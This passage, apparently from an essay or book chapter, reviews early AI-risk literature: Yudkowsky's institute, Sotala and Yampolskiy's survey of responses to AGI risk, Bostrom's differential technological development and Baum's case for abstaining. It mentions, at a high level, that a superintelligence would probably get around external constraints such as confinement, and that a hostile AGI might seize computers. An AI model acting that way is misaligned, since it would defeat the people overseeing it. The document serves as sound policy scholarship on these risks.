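The Singularity Institute gave a short answer to Joy two years after the book appeared. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) wrote that AI smarter than humans could help eradicate diseases and prevent nuclear disaster. They argued that these benefits and the competitive advantages of having AI would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce. The institute therefore concentrated on Friendly AI.

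This argument covers why countries would want to cheat, but not whether inspectors could catch them. It also assumes that governments would expect the benefits without taking the danger seriously.

Some American soldiers reasoned as the institute expected. The philosopher David Chalmers discussed the danger with staff and cadets at the West Point military academy, and a comment in the forum discussion *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* quotes his account. They agreed that the American government would not try to prevent advanced AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first.

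The institute did not entirely dismiss international agreements. Yudkowsky and colleagues also recommended research on how countries could cooperate to avoid an arms race, and on stable brain emulations.

### A survey of the whole field

Sotala and Yampolskiy made the broadest comparison. MIRI, as the institute was by then called, published their survey in 2013 as a 60-page report with more than 250 references. A shorter version, dated 2015, appeared in the journal *Physica Scripta* in December 2014. The survey favoured safe design, which is unsurprising because Sotala had been a researcher at MIRI, and MIRI had long favoured it.

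Sotala and Yampolskiy divided the proposals into three classes: actions by society, external constraints on a machine, and designs that make the machine itself safe. They required any remedy to include some way to ensure that most AGIs, and perhaps nearly all, are either safe or unable to do much harm. One laboratory building a safe machine is not enough if another can release a dangerous one.

| Response | Their verdict | Main reason |
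|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Unreasonable | It requires confidence that AGI is remote, that it is harmless, that nobody can usefully prepare, or that human extinction would not matter |
| Bring AGIs into society through law and trade | Less useful than work on safe design | Only safe AGIs could keep the others in line |
| Regulate research | Supported, with doubts | Many technologies have come under international rules, and an arms race would be one of the worst outcomes |
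| Enhance humans, mainly by uploading | Might buy time | AGIs would probably outpace uploads eventually |
| Relinquish AGI | Not viable | Nobody has permanently given up a comparable general technology |
| Constrain AGIs from outside | Useful for less advanced AGIs | A superintelligence would probably get around the constraints |
| Design AGIs to be safe | Best long-term hope | People will eventually need AGIs that are safe even when they act freely |

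One argument against doing nothing was a comparison with asteroids. Even on a high estimate, the chance of an impact that threatens civilisation in the next century is only about 0.1%, yet people generally think the danger is worth studying. AGI within a century seemed far more likely. The comparison justifies research, but it doesn't show which remedy the research should favour.

Sotala and Yampolskiy used the example of horses to answer people who trusted in trade. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after engines took over much of their work. Horses could always have kept their jobs at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed. Horses had no savings, but Hanson had hoped that humans could live on theirs, as retired people do, if AGIs obeyed the law. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that much cleverer machines could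 respect property rights and still trick people into trading everything away.

The survey began by listing regulation and merger among the most promising proposals for the medium term, along with confinement, "Oracle" AIs that only answer questions, and built-in weaknesses such as goals that are very easy to satisfy. Its conclusion said only that regulation and human enhancement could "somewhat reduce" the risk. The survey favored uploading over other forms of enhancement because engineers could record and change any part of an uploaded brain without surgery. Merger's high ranking therefore depended mostly on uploading, which the survey acknowledged might arrive too late.

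In the long term, they put most hope in value learning, in which a machine works out what people value and interprets those values as people would wish. They thought machines with human-like minds might be easier to build but less reliable. They agreed with those who favored research on safe AGI as the main solution.

But safe design alone does not pass their test. A team that finds a way to build safe AGI cannot make everyone else use it. Either the first safe AGI must be powerful enough to stop dangerous ones, as Yudkowsky hoped, or governments must make developers build safely. Sotala and Yampolskiy noted that confinement and Oracle AIs would not prevent other people from building unsafe machines, and the same is true of value learning. Regulation may therefore have to last much longer than their "medium term".

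### Supporting regulation but rejecting a ban

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought relinquishment had many of the same problems as regulation, only worse. Both require countries to agree and inspectors to find secret projects, so it is fair to ask how Sotala and Yampolskiy could support regulation but call relinquishment not viable.

One reason is that they judged relinquishment as a permanent measure. They objected that nobody had successfully given up a general-purpose technology "for good", whereas regulation might need to last only until somebody had a safe design. The required duration matters a lot, because an agreement with a 2% chance of collapsing each year has an 82% chance of lasting ten years but only a 36% chance of lasting fifty.

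The distinction is much weaker for a temporary ban. The review boards they discussed under regulation could impose complete bans, and Wilson's treaty could prohibit research until experts knew more. They also valued uploading because it might buy time, and a ban that collapsed after ten years would do the same. Their position is consistent if "relinquishment" means stopping permanently, but it does not justify excluding a long pause from the regulation they supported.

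They also appealed to precedent unevenly. Nobody had permanently given up a technology like AGI, but nobody had made a superintelligence safe either. They could reasonably prefer design because success would bring the benefits of AGI as well as safety, but those benefits don't make design more likely to work.

### Bostrom on which technology comes first

People often argue that banning a technology is pointless because somebody will develop it eventually. Bostrom called his careful version of this claim the technological completion conjecture. As the EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* summarises it, people will eventually obtain every technological capability the laws of physics allow, provided they do not stop scientific and technological development.

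The condition matters because supporters of broad relinquishment want to stop development, so the conjecture doesn't show that they must fail. A review on the website Fourmilab of his 2014 book listed a deliberate decision to relinquish the technology among the few things that could prevent superintelligence, along with a physical limit on computing and the collapse of society.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argued that even if a technology is inevitable, people may be able to influence when it arrives and which technologies come before it. He noticed that scientists call cutting funding for a dangerous field futile because the discoveries will come anyway, but rarely say that increasing funding is futile for the same reason. If more funding can speed up research, cutting funding can presumably slow it down.

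His alternative to a ban was differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce the danger. He had proposed it in 2002 under the name "differential technological progress". It can partly succeed, because each year a dangerous technology is delayed gives people another year to prepare. Like Yudkowsky, and for much the same reason, he wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology.

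It is hard to know what to slow down. Sotala and Yampolskiy gave the example of better communication networks, which might give a hostile AGI more computers to seize or might be harder to attack. Some people wanted to delay work on AGI until theorists understood safety, while others wanted to start early, when slow hardware would keep progress gradual.

Safety research can also speed up the technology it is supposed to control. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on safety, showed that a system could learn a task from people's judgments of its behaviour. OpenAI later used a version of this method to make ChatGPT more helpful, and the chatbot's success intensified the AI race.

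### Baum on whether to build the machine at all

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the survey dealt mainly with how to make AGI safe. Seth Baum's *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (2014) addressed whether people should build it. Baum, who directed a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, compared the choice to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. A comfortable person would refuse, but someone poor and seriously ill might accept.

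Baum thought that refusing to build AGI would keep humanity in control of its fate, but he saw three complications. A Friendly AGI might end poverty and pollution. It might also prevent human extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war. And AGI could develop from ordinary computers and narrow AI, so avoiding it might mean giving up much of the technology the economy depends on.

He gave an example in which AGI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but humanity has a 60% chance of dying out without it. Launching the AGI then looks better, because it raises the chance of survival from 40% to 50%. But the example leaves out waiting. Suppose the 60% risk is spread evenly over a century. A ten-year delay would then carry about a 9% risk of extinction. If safety research during those years cut the risk from AGI to 40%, the overall chance of survival would be about 55%, which is better than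 launching now or never launching. Bostrom hoped for this kind of gain from better timing.

Baum concluded that abstaining from AGI might be best for civilisation in the long term, even if people suffered without it. He also suggested making it less tempting to gamble on AGI by improving ordinary life, for example by reducing poverty and greenhouse gas emissions. These measures are worthwhile anyway, but they would have little effect on developers who are not desperate, such as the companies that now lead in AI, which are among the richest in the world.

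All these writers thought that a safe AGI could do enormous good and that an unsafe one could kill everyone. They differed most over abstention, which Yudkowsky thought impossible and Sotala and Yampolskiy thought not viable. Bostrom preferred to influence the order and timing of technologies, while Baum considered abstention a serious option. They disagreed partly because they asked different questions. Baum mainly asked whether abstention would be good for humanity, and he admitted that it would be difficult, while Sotala and Yampolskiy asked whether anyone could make it work. Someone could consistently agree with both, and would then have good reason to look for ways to enforce a long delay.
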